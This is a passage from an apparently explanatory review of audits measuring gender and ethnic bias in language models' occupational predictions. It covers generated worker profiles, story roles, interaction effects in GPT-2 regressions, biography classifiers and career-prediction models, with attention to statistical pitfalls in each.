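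Stating in the prompt that the person had a university degree doubled the odds that OLMo 3 would portray that person as a woman, whatever the job. The prompts in the other two audits didn't mention education, so their results may not carry over to prompts that do.

### Errors by ethnic group

The profiles from the four models in the profile study were also less ethnically varied than the workforce, though here the models differed more from one another. In a typical job, 97% of the workers in DeepSeek's profiles belonged to one ethnic group, compared with 86% for Mistral, 79% for GPT-4 and 62% for Gemini.

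Averaged over all jobs and models, the predicted share of White workers was 31 points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high. Some individual errors were far larger. Mistral over-predicted the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek over-predicted the Asian share of librarians by 82.

Housekeepers are the clearest case of exaggeration. About half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, and the four models over-predicted that share by roughly 48 percentage points. Even Gemini, the most varied of the four, made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic. GPT-2 instead under-predicted the Hispanic share, at only about 15% of its cleaners, housekeepers and maids.

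Part of the error for White workers comes from the benchmark, which counts most Hispanic workers as White too. The prompt allowed the models to give a worker several labels, but they did so for fewer than 1% of workers. In the workforce data, the overlap among cooks is about 33%. According to the study's appendix, this overlap consists largely of Hispanic workers who also report a race, though the main text describes the models' rare use of several labels as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity.

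If the models and the benchmark both counted each worker once, the four average errors would add up to about zero, but they add up to −11 points (−31 − 9 + 17 + 12). Nearly all of the double counting affects White workers, so roughly 10 of the 31 points in their error probably come from the benchmark. The remaining error of about 20 points would still be the largest of the four.

### Which errors hold across models and methods

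An average over all jobs can hide the shift in a typical one, so the next table gives each model's published shift, in percentage points, for a job in which the group's real share is at the median.

| Group | Median real share (%) | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79 | −23.7 | −44.3 | −34.6 | −17.7 |
| Black | 11 | −10.9 | −10.8 | −11.1 | −10.6 |
| Hispanic | 18 | +4.7 | +6.8 | +12.5 | −0.5 |
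| Asian | 4 | −2.8 | +12.6 | −4.1 | −3.7 |

The result for Black workers is the most consistent. In a job where about 11% of workers are Black, all four models predict almost none. The models predict substantial numbers of Black workers in only a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver for GPT-4. Ordinary regression gives nearly the same result, with predicted shares of about 0% to 2%. Every model also under-predicts White workers under both methods.

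The result for Asian workers is less certain. The models predict a share that is 12 points too high on average, yet three of the four under-predict it in the median job. A few jobs with extreme errors, such as biologist and librarian, raise the average, while the models predict almost no Asian workers in many others. With ordinary regression, the shifts for Mistral and DeepSeek become positive, at about 2 and 5 points. Van der Linden and colleagues describe Asian workers as generally over-represented, but it would be more precise to say that these models concentrate them in a few professions.

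A model can match the workforce's overall ethnic variety and still get the groups' shares wrong. On a measure of how evenly a job's workers are spread across ethnic groups, Gemini averages 1.26, close to the workforce figure of 1.32, but it has the largest error for White workers of any model.

### Which group looks worst predicted

As with GPT-2, the ranking of groups depends on whether the error is measured in points or relative to a group's size. The table compares the average errors with each group's share of the 2019 workforce, using the same shares as for GPT-2. The last two columns are approximate because the 41 jobs don't have exactly the same make-up as the whole workforce.

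| Group | Average error (points) | Workforce share (%) | Error as a percentage of that share | Predicted share ÷ real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | 77.7 | −40 | 0.6 |
| Black | −9 | 12.3 | −73 | 0.27 |
| Hispanic | +17 | 17.6 | +97 | 2.0 |
| Asian | +12 | 6.5 | +185 | 2.8 |

The models' error in percentage points is largest for White workers and smallest for Black workers. Relative to each group's actual share, the error is largest for Asian workers, whose predicted share is almost three times their actual share.

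Percentage errors make over-prediction look worse than under-prediction, though, because a model can't under-predict a group by more than 100% but can over-predict it by any amount. Ratios treat the two directions equally. Correcting the predictions would mean multiplying the predicted number of Black workers by 3.7 and dividing the predicted number of Asian workers by 2.8. By this measure, Black workers are the worst predicted group, although they have the smallest error in percentage points.

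The error for Black workers is small in percentage points only because they make up just 12% of the workforce. A model can underestimate their share by at most 12 points on average, and these models underestimate it by about three quarters of that.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages but not in the squared errors that Kirk and colleagues used, so the error sizes can't be compared directly with GPT-2's.

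### Who helps and who needs help

Counting the workers in each job doesn't show what roles they play. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues studied those roles in 500,000 very short stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. About 150,000 of the stories are set at work and cover 15 occupations. The prompts never mention race or gender, apart from describing the main character as "American".

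Half of the workplace prompts feature one main character, such as a doctor working overtime. The other half have two characters with unequal power, such as a software developer who mentors a new employee. The researchers identified gender from pronouns and titles, and estimated race from first names using records of people who had reported their own race. They divided each name among racial groups according to the share of people with that name in each group. For example, they counted each Maria as 72.3% Hispanic because 72.3% of the Marias in those records were Hispanic.

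They then calculated a subordination ratio for each group:

subordination ratio = group's share of the less powerful characters ÷ group's share of the more powerful characters

The ratio is 1 when a group is equally common in both roles. In the workplace stories, it was 0.69 for White men and 3.75 for Asian women. For Asian men it was 0.86, which is not reliably different from 1. An average for all Asian people, or for all women, would have hidden that difference.

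The counts for particular names show how this happens:

| Name | Main character in a one-person story | More powerful character | Less powerful character |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 11,307 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Sarah | 8,731 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| Maria | 696 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Priya | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| Jamal | 1 | 1 | 154 |

John and Sarah together account for more than a quarter of the main characters in the one-person stories. Maria appears mostly as someone who needs help, and Priya appears only in that role. In one of PaLM 2's stories, John is a software developer who helps Priya, a new employee from India, adjust to American work culture.

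Shieh and colleagues also report much larger ratios, such as 352 for Asian women in Claude 2.0's workplace stories. These ratios come from stories with names strongly associated with one group. They are so large partly because the more powerful character almost never has such a name, so the denominator is close to zero. This makes the size of the ratios unstable, but names such as Priya clearly go to the less powerful character more often.

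The word "American" in the prompts may have contributed by making the models more likely to give the main character a name they associate with White Americans. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* that such cues worsened the portrayal of other nationalities. But the focus on the United States persisted in new stories from GPT-4.1 Nano when the prompts named other countries instead.

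The stories and the profiles seem to differ in their proportions of White and Asian people. Shieh and colleagues found that workplace stories over-represented White characters, at 1.34 times their share of the US population, and under-represented every other group. The profiles had too few White workers and too many Asian and Hispanic ones.

Some of this disagreement comes from the benchmarks. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the White share of the population as 59.3%, which excludes Hispanic people. Multiplying it by 1.34 gives about 79%, close to the 77.7% of the workforce that the CPS counts as White. By the profile study's standard, the stories would have had roughly the right share of White characters.

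The rest of the disagreement is probably due to the prompts. In the stories, at least 71% of characters were White for every model and setting, including GPT-4. When GPT-4 had to fill in an ethnicity field, the median job was only about 55% White. A story needs only a name, and the models usually used a common one such as John or Sarah. An ethnicity field requires the model to output a group, so ethnicity may influence its choice more directly. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different versions of GPT-4 and different ways of identifying ethnicity.

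### What the newest audits cover

The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and some are no longer available. No published audit appears to have compared a 2026 model's predictions of jobs or workers with workforce data. The large audits published in 2026 study other questions. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measures hiring decisions by twelve to fourteen models, using 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to compare Black and White applicants. This method can detect unequal treatment of applicants, but it does not show which gender or ethnicity a model predicts for workers in a given job.

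Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. They found that harmful stereotypes change with the language of the prompt and often target groups that are prominent where that language is spoken. Results from English prompts about US jobs therefore may not apply elsewhere, but the study doesn't compare the stories with employment figures.

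Neither van der Linden and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured women's share of a job within each ethnic group, so neither study can show whether GPT-2's under-prediction of, for example, Hispanic women among receptionists has reversed. Chen and colleagues did not record ethnicity. Van der Linden and colleagues recorded gender and ethnicity for every worker and released the profiles, so the models' shares could be calculated, but the workforce tables lack the real figures to compare them with.

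Housekeepers are an exception because the models' predictions are so extreme. If 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers are Hispanic, nearly all the women among them must be Hispanic. Women make up close to 90% of housekeepers in the workforce, and the profiles generally over-represented women. If Gemini at least matched the real share of women, about 89% of its housekeepers were Hispanic women. The real figure can't be much above 50%, the share for Hispanic women and men combined. Gemini would therefore over-predict Hispanic women in this job by nearly 40 points, whereas GPT-2 under-predicted them by 34.

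## Does the combination of gender and ethnicity add anything beyond each on its own?

In GPT-2 the combination changes the predictions for some jobs, but gender alone has a much larger influence. Kirk and colleagues tested four interaction effects, one per ethnic group, for each of 55 jobs, and about 30% of these effects were statistically significant. The results of later studies conflict on whether such effects exist, partly because the studies used different tasks and partly because most didn't test for an interaction directly.

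### Adding two separate effects

As an example, the table shows the percentage of each group that GPT-2 predicts are nurses. The figures for men are estimates from the published chart, and all four figures are rounded.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4 | 11 |
| Hispanic | 2.2 | 14 |

GPT-2 calls 1.4% of White men nurses. The share is 0.8 percentage points higher for Hispanic men and 9.6 points higher for White women. If the two effects added up, the share for Hispanic women would be 11.8% (1.4 + 0.8 + 9.6). It is actually 14%, so the interaction effect is +2.2 points.

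The answer changes if the effects are measured in log-odds. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Adding effects in log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds. "Hispanic" multiplies a man's odds of being called a nurse by about 1.6, and "woman" multiplies a White person's odds by about 8.7. Multiplying White men's odds by both numbers gives a prediction of about 16% for Hispanic women. The actual figure is lower, at 14%, so the interaction effect becomes negative.

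The choice of scale could even determine whether the interaction is statistically significant. With roughly 6,000 usable completions per group, a test in percentage points would probably find an interaction, and a test in log-odds would not. Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many more people get the job, while odds are better for comparing rare jobs with common ones. An interaction appears on every scale only if it is a reversal, in which women get a job more often than men in one ethnic group and less often in another.

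Gender and ethnicity can also have a larger effect together than either has alone without interacting. If GPT-2 had predicted "nurse" for exactly 11.8% of Hispanic women, that would still be a higher share than for White women or Hispanic men. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM GerryMandering* that many audits treat this kind of result as evidence of intersectional bias. They built 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, each with 738 groups defined by two attributes. The usual criterion, which flags a group when it is further from the average than either attribute alone, flagged 66 groups per dataset, while a test against the sum of the separate effects flagged 0.09.

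Rahul and colleagues then applied both tests to 13 open models, which had rated invented people in India on personality and mental health questionnaires. The additive test flagged 3.0% of groups and the usual criterion 7.1%, and the two mostly flagged different groups. So real interactions occur in language models, but claims of "compounded" bias need to be tested against the sum of the separate effects.

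### The GPT-2 regressions

Kirk and colleagues made that comparison in log-odds. They fitted a separate logistic regression to every job that appeared in at least 0.25% of completions. There were 262 in total: 55 for ethnicity, 64 for religion, 72 for sexuality and 71 for politics. For ethnicity, the equation is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁W + Σ γ꜀E꜀ + Σ δ꜀(E꜀ × W)

Here *p* is the probability that GPT-2 predicts the job. W is 1 if the prompt uses "woman" and 0 if it uses "man". E꜀ is 1 if the prompt includes ethnicity *c* and 0 otherwise. The sums run over Asian, Black, Hispanic and White.

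| Term | Meaning, with Hispanic as the example |
|---|---|
| β₀ | log-odds of the job for "the man" |
| β₁ | change from "the man" to "the woman" |
| γ | change from "the man" to "the Hispanic man" |
| δ | further change for "the Hispanic woman", beyond β₁ + γ |

If δ is 0.4, for example, a Hispanic woman's odds of getting the job are about 1.5 times what the separate effects predict (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). If δ is zero, her odds are exactly what the separate effects predict.

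The reference point is a prompt with no ethnicity, not a prompt about White people. The ethnicity terms therefore compare men of each ethnicity with men whose ethnicity isn't given, and each interaction shows how naming an ethnicity changes the gap between women and men. Part of that change could come from naming any ethnicity. Testing whether the change differs between Hispanic and White women would require comparing two δ terms, and Kirk and colleagues didn't publish such comparisons.

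The next table shows how often each term was significant. The number of jobs is calculated from the published percentages.

| Term | Significant (% of 55 regressions) | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 71 | 39 |
| Hispanic | 64 | 35 |
| Black | 55 | 30 |
| White | 49 | 27 |
| Asian | 42 | 23 |
| Woman × Hispanic | 38 | 21 |
| Woman × Black | 36 | 20 |
| Woman × Asian | 29 | 16 |
| Woman × White | 16 | 9 |

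For most jobs, the prediction for "the White woman" is close to what would be expected from "woman" and "White" separately. Interactions are more common for Hispanic and Black women. The share of significant interactions isn't unusual for ethnicity, since it averaged 26% to 31% in all four sets of regressions.

A few of the failures to find an effect are artefacts. About three of the 55 regressions probably failed because GPT-2 never predicted the job for some groups, and odds of zero have no logarithm. Babysitter, which GPT-2 predicted for no man of any named ethnicity, is the kind of job that causes this. Kirk and colleagues show the failed regressions as having no significant terms, although they may include the most gendered jobs.

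### What significance means here

Kirk and colleagues counted an interaction as significant at p < 0.05, meaning that an effect at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the true effect were zero. They tested four interactions in each of 55 regressions, or 220 in total, so about 11 would be significant by chance even if GPT-2 had no interactions. About 66 were significant. Chance can't explain most of these, but it could explain some, and the totals don't show which.

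The simplest stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here would give about 0.0002. Rahul and colleagues ran separate interaction regressions, as in the GPT-2 study, on artificial data without interactions. With the usual standard errors, they found at least one false interaction in every dataset, even after a Bonferroni correction. Standard errors that allow for uneven noise reduced this to about 3% of datasets. The problem is probably less serious for GPT-2, because each completion either names a job or doesn't, and the noise in a yes-or-no outcome follows from its probability.

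With a sample this large, significance also depends on how common a job is. If GPT-2 gives a job to about 5% of every group, with 7,000 completions per group, an interaction would have to multiply the odds by at least 1.24 to be significant. For a job at 0.25%, it would have to multiply them by about 2.5. The tests can therefore detect a small effect for a common job such as waitress but miss a large one for a rare job.

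Interactions are also harder to detect than separate effects, because they involve four groups of completions instead of two, and each group adds noise. In the 5% example, the woman term has to multiply the odds by only 1.16 to be detected. This difference in detectability accounts for some of the gap between 71% for the woman term and 38% or less for the interactions. Generating more completions would raise all these percentages, even if GPT-2 stayed the same.

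All of the completions about ethnicity start from one template, so a significant result means that the effect would probably reappear if someone ran the same sentence again. Even a large sample can't show whether the effect would appear with other prompts. Rahul and colleagues reworded their prompts and found that their main interactions mostly involved the same groups, but the direction of the effects depended on the wording.

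### How much the interactions explain

Kirk and colleagues measured the size of the effects by how much each set of terms improved the regression's fit, using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − ln(L₁) ÷ ln(L₀)

L₁ is the probability that the regression assigns to the actual completions, and L₀ is the probability without information about gender or ethnicity. Adding the woman term to a regression that already had the ethnicity terms raised R² by an average of 3.22 percentage points, and then adding the interactions raised it by another 0.40. By this measure, gender explains about eight times as much as the interactions.

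Both R² values are small, as they always are when predicting the occupation in an individual completion. Even someone who knew that GPT-2 gives "nurse" as the job in exactly 14% of its completions for Hispanic women couldn't predict which completions those would be.

The order of the steps also reduces the interactions' measured contribution, because they can only explain variation that the separate terms leave unexplained. Suppose a model gives a job to 1% of White men, White women and Hispanic men, but to 3% of Hispanic women. Most people would call that an effect of the combination, since neither gender nor ethnicity makes any difference alone. Yet the separate terms would raise R² by about 2.2 points and the interaction by only 0.6, because the separate terms can predict 2.7% for Hispanic women with only small errors for the other three groups.

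So the 0.40 is compatible with some strong interactions. It is also an average over 55 jobs, and the gains varied considerably across them. Still, gender's large lead is consistent with the lists of top jobs, which differ far more between women and men than between ethnic groups.

### Gender and nationality

Two later studies cross gender with nationality instead of ethnicity. Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs and salaries for a friend who had just lost a job in the United States. The prompt indicated the friend's gender with a pronoun and said the friend might have to return to a particular country, such as Mexico or India. The researchers ran three versions of the prompt 50 times for each pronoun and country.

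ChatGPT recommended software and quality assurance jobs about equally to women and men of every nationality except Mexican. It recommended them more often to Mexican women than to Mexican men, and for some prompts only to the women. This looks like an interaction between gender and nationality, but it rests on few cases, because fewer than 15% of the answers about Mexicans mentioned these jobs. If there were 12 such answers, for example, chance would be an unlikely explanation if all 12 were about women, but quite plausible if only nine were.

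There is also a ceiling effect. For the other nationalities, over 90% of answers to two of the prompts included these jobs, which leaves little room for a gender gap to appear.

A group can face a severe disadvantage without any interaction between gender and nationality. ChatGPT's median suggested salary was $30,000 for Mexican men and $29,000 for Mexican women, but at least $85,000 for every other named nationality. LLaMA's gender gaps varied more. Women's median was $17,000 below men's for people from Spain but $7,000 above it for people from Russia. These differences may be mostly noise, because Salinas and colleagues didn't test whether they exceed chance, and LLaMA sometimes suggested salaries of over a million dollars.

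*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) extended this design to 300,000 prompts in English, Spanish and German, covering 25 countries of origin and four sets of pronouns, two of them non-binary. The prompts also varied the country where the friend was living, which had no consistent effect. All five models belong to the Llama family, and only two answered in all three languages. Another language model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 broad categories, and people who checked a sample agreed with 87.6% of its choices.

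They report that bias against combinations of gender and country persists even when a model seems balanced on each attribute separately. An invented example shows how this is possible. The figures are the percentage of each group that a model recommends for management jobs.

| | Country A | Country B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Women | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | |

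An audit of gender alone would show 10% for both men and women, and an audit of country alone would show 10% for both countries. The separate effects are therefore zero and predict 10% for every combination of gender and country, so the entire pattern is an interaction. The gender gap also runs in opposite directions in the two countries, so the interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

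However, the argument only works if the balance on each attribute is close to exact. If a model favors men and Canadians, adding the two effects will put Canadian men well ahead of Colombian women without any interaction. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues write that the biases were "not simply additive but compounded", but they didn't fit an additive model. They measured how far each distribution was from equal shares, which can't distinguish additive biases from compounded ones.

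Their main examples also come from models with clear bias on single attributes. One is Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Basque. For people from Canada, it often suggested project management with masculine pronouns and caregiving or cleaning with feminine ones. But Latxa had a strong gender bias overall, and a gender gap among Canadians is evidence of an interaction only if the gap differs for other countries.

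### Instruction tuning and prompt language

Instruction tuning was associated with lower bias in this study. Llama 3 Instruct had the most even results for gender, country and the two combined. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, also gave more even results than Llama 2 itself.

Part of this improvement may come from the amount of data. In English, Llama 3 produced 7,837 job suggestions and Llama 3 Instruct produced 281,124. For each combination of country and pronoun, that is about 78 suggestions from Llama 3 and about 2,800 from the tuned version, divided among 22 job categories. Small samples look uneven even when the underlying probabilities are equal. The tuned model also listed around nine jobs per answer, and a long list is likely to cover the same common categories for everyone. A fair comparison would need samples of equal size and perhaps only the first job in each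 answer.

Spanish prompts gave more balanced results than English or German ones in both versions of Llama 3. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that this is because Spanish speakers often leave out pronouns, so a model may give them less weight. Sample size could also explain the result for the untuned version, which suggested far more jobs in Spanish than in English, but not for the tuned version, which suggested fewer.

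Training on Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, didn't reduce Latxa's gender bias. Its scores were up to four times those of Llama 2 when the friend lived in the United States. The researchers prompted Latxa only in English, though, so it might behave differently in Basque.

### A recruitment study with no interaction

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested for an interaction between race and gender in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* and found none. They told six small open models to act as a job seeker of a stated race and gender and rate their interest in a job advertisement from 1 to 10. Each of the 20 jobs had two advertisements, one with inclusive wording and one with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which researchers have linked to the exclusion of minority candidates.

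Race had a large effect. In a version that left out gender, the exclusionary wording lowered interest by 1.60 points for Black job seekers and 0.68 points for White job seekers. Gender made almost no difference. With the exclusionary wording, the average score was 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men, and the gap between women and men was at most 0.16 points in every racial group.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested for an interaction by checking whether the gender gap differed between races. The p-values were 0.62 for the inclusive advertisements and 0.21 for the others. These non-significant results don't rule out an interaction, but the scores limit how large it could be. If every gender gap lies between −0.16 and +0.16, no two can differ by more than 0.32 points.

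Kitahara and Yamaguchi suspect that their advertisements explain the result. They chose the wording for its racial associations, which may have left little for gender to influence. They contrast their result with two hiring audits that found Black men fared worst and didn't manipulate the wording in this way.

Another likely reason is the role the models played. Gender affected the scores when the same models acted as recruiters. Women's scores averaged 6.72 for advertisements with words such as "competitive" and 7.53 for those with words such as "supportive". When the models acted as job seekers, women's scores barely changed. The test that combined race with gender used only the job seeker role, in which gender alone had little effect.

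Résumé screening can give a different result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports significant interactions between race and gender in two versions of Google's Gemini (p = 0.023 and p = 0.029). But the study covers about a dozen model versions and describes these tests as exploratory, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

### Invented people

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) let the models choose each person's identity instead of stating it themselves. For their Persona Brainstorm Audit, they asked each model to invent 20 "diverse user profiles" at a time, including gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class and occupation. They collected 10,000 profiles from each of 12 models, which range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and include three from Mistral.

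Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. Rescaled so that anything above 1 counts as a very large effect, the average for occupation was 0.98 with gender and 1.09 with ethnicity. In GPT-5, it was 1.07 with gender and 1.37 with ethnicity. Ethnicity therefore seems to matter at least as much as gender for these models' choice of occupation, unlike in GPT-2. But each attribute was scored separately, so these results don't show whether the two interact.

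The intersectional part of the audit combines gender with sexual orientation, rather than ethnicity, and compares the combinations with social class. In several models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, bisexual men were often lower class, while bisexual women were mostly middle class. Cao and colleagues present this as a disparity that single-attribute scores hide. It may well be an interaction, but they compared the percentages by eye in heatmaps and did not test them against the sum of the separate effects. The audit therefore neither supports nor contradicts the finding of no interaction between race and gender in recruitment.

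### How the task could change the answer

The choice of outcome probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that completes a sentence or recommends a job can choose from hundreds of occupations, and an interaction may affect only a few of them. A single score from 1 to 10 can miss these effects. For example, a model could steer Hispanic women toward cleaning and Black women toward home care, yet rate both groups as equally interested, on average, in an advertisement for a data analyst.

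The prompts also differ in what they include besides gender and ethnicity. Mentioning that someone may have to return to Mexico indicates immigration status as well as nationality, and either could affect the recommended jobs. Asking for 20 diverse people in one answer makes the model more likely to balance them against one another, which can create or hide associations between attributes. The GPT-2 study avoids both problems by using short, separate prompts.

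These differences make it hard to confirm or refute the GPT-2 result with the later studies. None of them does all three of combining gender with ethnicity, letting the model choose a job, and testing the result against the separate effects. Doing so for a current model would require running the same ten prompts in several wordings, with equal sample sizes and a correction for the number of tests.

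## What happens when the model sees a real person's biography, job title or name?

Occupation classifiers identify a person's job from their biography less often when few people of that person's gender do the job. In the same biographies, the gaps between white and non-white people are much smaller. When a model is given only a name, the result depends on the task. GPT-2 predicts nearly the same jobs for women's and men's names, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 usually pick a white woman's name when asked to choose between equally qualified applicants.

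Most of the prompts so far described invented people, so no answer could be right or wrong about an individual. When a prompt describes a real person, the model's answer can be checked against that person's record.

### Recognising a person's occupation

The usual measure is the true positive rate, which is the percentage of people in a group with a given job whom the model correctly places in that job. If a classifier recognises 70 of 100 male surgeons, its true positive rate for male surgeons is 70%. The gap between two groups is one rate minus the other. Each rate covers a single group, so a large group doesn't automatically get a large error, unlike in the GPT-2 comparison, where White workers did.

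For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Each biography opened with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which the researchers removed before training three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They took each person's gender from the pronouns. One classifier used only which words appeared, another averaged numerical representations of the words, and the third, a small neural network, processed the words in order. All three are far simpler than current language models.

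Surgeons show why the gap matters. In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women's share of the correctly recognised surgeons was:

(0.146 × 0.545) ÷ (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

Women therefore fell from 14.6% of surgeons to 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. The smaller group's share shrinks in this way in any job where that group also has the lower true positive rate.

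Repeated filtering makes the loss worse. If only the recognised surgeons went on to another round with the same rates, women would make up 9.2% of the group after two rounds and 7.2% after three. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their neural network, in which the gap also widened as women's share fell. This is a possible risk rather than a forecast, since real professions also take in new people. The calculation also leaves out people the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons, whom a recruiter would also see.

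Across occupations, the larger women's share of a job, the better the classifiers recognised women in it compared with men, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. In female-dominated jobs, the classifiers therefore usually recognised men less well, which pushes women's share of the recognised workers above their real share. GPT-2 understated women's share in most of these jobs, while the newer models overstated it among the workers they invented.

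### Removing names and pronouns

When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his", the gender gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But the gaps remained large in some occupations, and their correlation with the share of women in the occupation was still between 0.71 and 0.74.

The remaining text still contained information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, new classifiers correctly guessed the gender of a biography's subject 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother". Women and men in the same occupation may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things.

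In another test, the researchers isolated the effect of the pronouns by removing first names and swapping the gendered words in each biography, leaving everything else alone. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. Some of the changes followed stereotypes. For example, the simplest classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of these women as models.

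### Gaps by race

*Bias in Bios* covers only gender. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied race as well as gender in the same biographies in *What's in a Name?* (2019). They calculated a gap for every occupation and took the square root of the average squared gap. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Biographies | Typical gender gap | Typical race gap | Largest gender gap | Largest race gap |
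|---|---|---|---|---|
| With first names and pronouns | 17.3 | 5.1 | 51.1 | 12.1 |
| Without them | 11.1 | 4.9 | 38.5 | 12.3 |

The typical gender gap was more than three times the race gap. Removing names and pronouns cut the gender gap by about a third but hardly affected the race gap, so the race gap probably came from something else in the text. These figures don't show which racial group the classifier recognised more often.

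The race figures are also much less reliable, because nobody in the dataset had stated their race. Romanov and colleagues inferred it from names, using only two categories, white and non-white. They classed each first name and each last name as white if more than half of the people with that name were white. If a person's first and last names fell in the same category, they put the person in that category. Otherwise, they in effect assigned the person's race at random.

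Wrong labels make a real gap look smaller. Suppose that 20% of the people labelled white are not white, and that 30% of those labelled non-white are white. If the classifier recognises a proportion *W* of white people and *N* of the others, the measured gap is:

(0.8W + 0.2N) − (0.3W + 0.7N) = 0.5 × (W − N)

The measured gap is then half the true gap. These error rates are hypothetical, and the formula assumes that mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their group, but the coin tosses alone must have diluted the gap somewhat. Combining all non-white people into one category could hide more of the differences, because a low rate for one group may offset a high rate for another.

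Chance has the opposite effect. Random variation in small occupations adds to the total because squared gaps can't be negative. If 350 rappers were tested, half of them in each racial category, an 80% recognition rate would typically produce a gap of around 4 points by chance. Most occupations have many more biographies than that, but when the typical race gap is 5 points, it is hard to say how much of it is real.

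The study mainly aimed to reduce the gaps without using information about anyone's race or gender. During training, the method penalised the classifier if the probability it gave to a person's true occupation varied with the numerical representation of their name. On a dataset about income, the stronger version cut the typical gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points. On the biographies, the gender gap fell at best from 17.3 to 16.5 points, and the race gap from 5.1 to 4.7.

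### The same job title in two genders

German job titles usually mark gender. A male author is an "Autor" and a female author is an "Autorin". This matters for official statistics because survey respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and a person or program must assign each answer to a standard category.

In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025) tested whether the masculine or feminine ending of a German job title affects which occupational categories a model matches it to. They used five embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. Each model compared a job title with the 1,286 categories of the German occupational classification and returned the five closest. The titles came from a 2019 telephone survey, where 39 appeared in both masculine and feminine forms.

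Between 54% and 82% of the pairs received different top-five lists, depending on the model and on how the researchers described the categories. A pair counted as different if even one of the five suggestions differed, so these percentages may make the differences seem larger than they are. "Autor" and "Autorin" shared their first suggestion but differed on three of the five. The masculine form produced categories such as composer, while the feminine form produced editor and notary.

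Professional coders had already classified every answer, so the researchers could check whether each model's list included the correct category. OpenAI's model included it about 62% of the time, and the other four did so roughly 50% of the time. The largest gender difference was in one set-up of OpenAI's model, which was right for 72% of feminine titles and 54% of masculine ones. IBM's model was 15 points more accurate for masculine titles in one set-up.

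With only 39 pairs, though, 72% and 54% are 28 and 21 titles. A difference of seven titles is modest evidence, especially as it is the largest of 35 comparisons (five models with seven set-ups each). The man and woman who gave a pair of titles may also have done somewhat different work, so their correct categories may have differed. The study clearly shows that a title's ending changes the models' suggestions, but not that the models are generally less accurate for one gender.

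### Predicting a real person's next job

A career history gives a model much more information than a job title. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) converted the records of people in three long-running US surveys into text resembling résumés. They trained Meta's Llama 2 further on these texts to predict each person's next occupation from 335 possibilities.

They measured accuracy with perplexity:

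perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual next job. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely jobs. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect.

The further training greatly improved the predictions. On the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the largest of the surveys, the trained model's perplexity was about 8.2. The original Llama 2 scored 20.7 on a sample of the same records, even with a list of the valid job titles and ten example résumés in its prompt. A simple table of how often people move from one occupation to another scored 14.6. The original model's suggestions sounded plausible, but it predicted real careers less well than the table did. Even for the trained models, perplexity rose to about 23 for people who changed occupation.

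Athey and colleagues also tested how much the trained model used gender and ethnicity. They kept the model fixed, replaced these details in the test records with values from randomly chosen people, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Survey | Perplexity with real details | Ethnicity scrambled | Gender scrambled | Both scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | 8.18 | 8.45 | 9.22 | 9.37 |
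| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, 1979 group | 8.33 | 8.40 | 9.18 | 9.23 |
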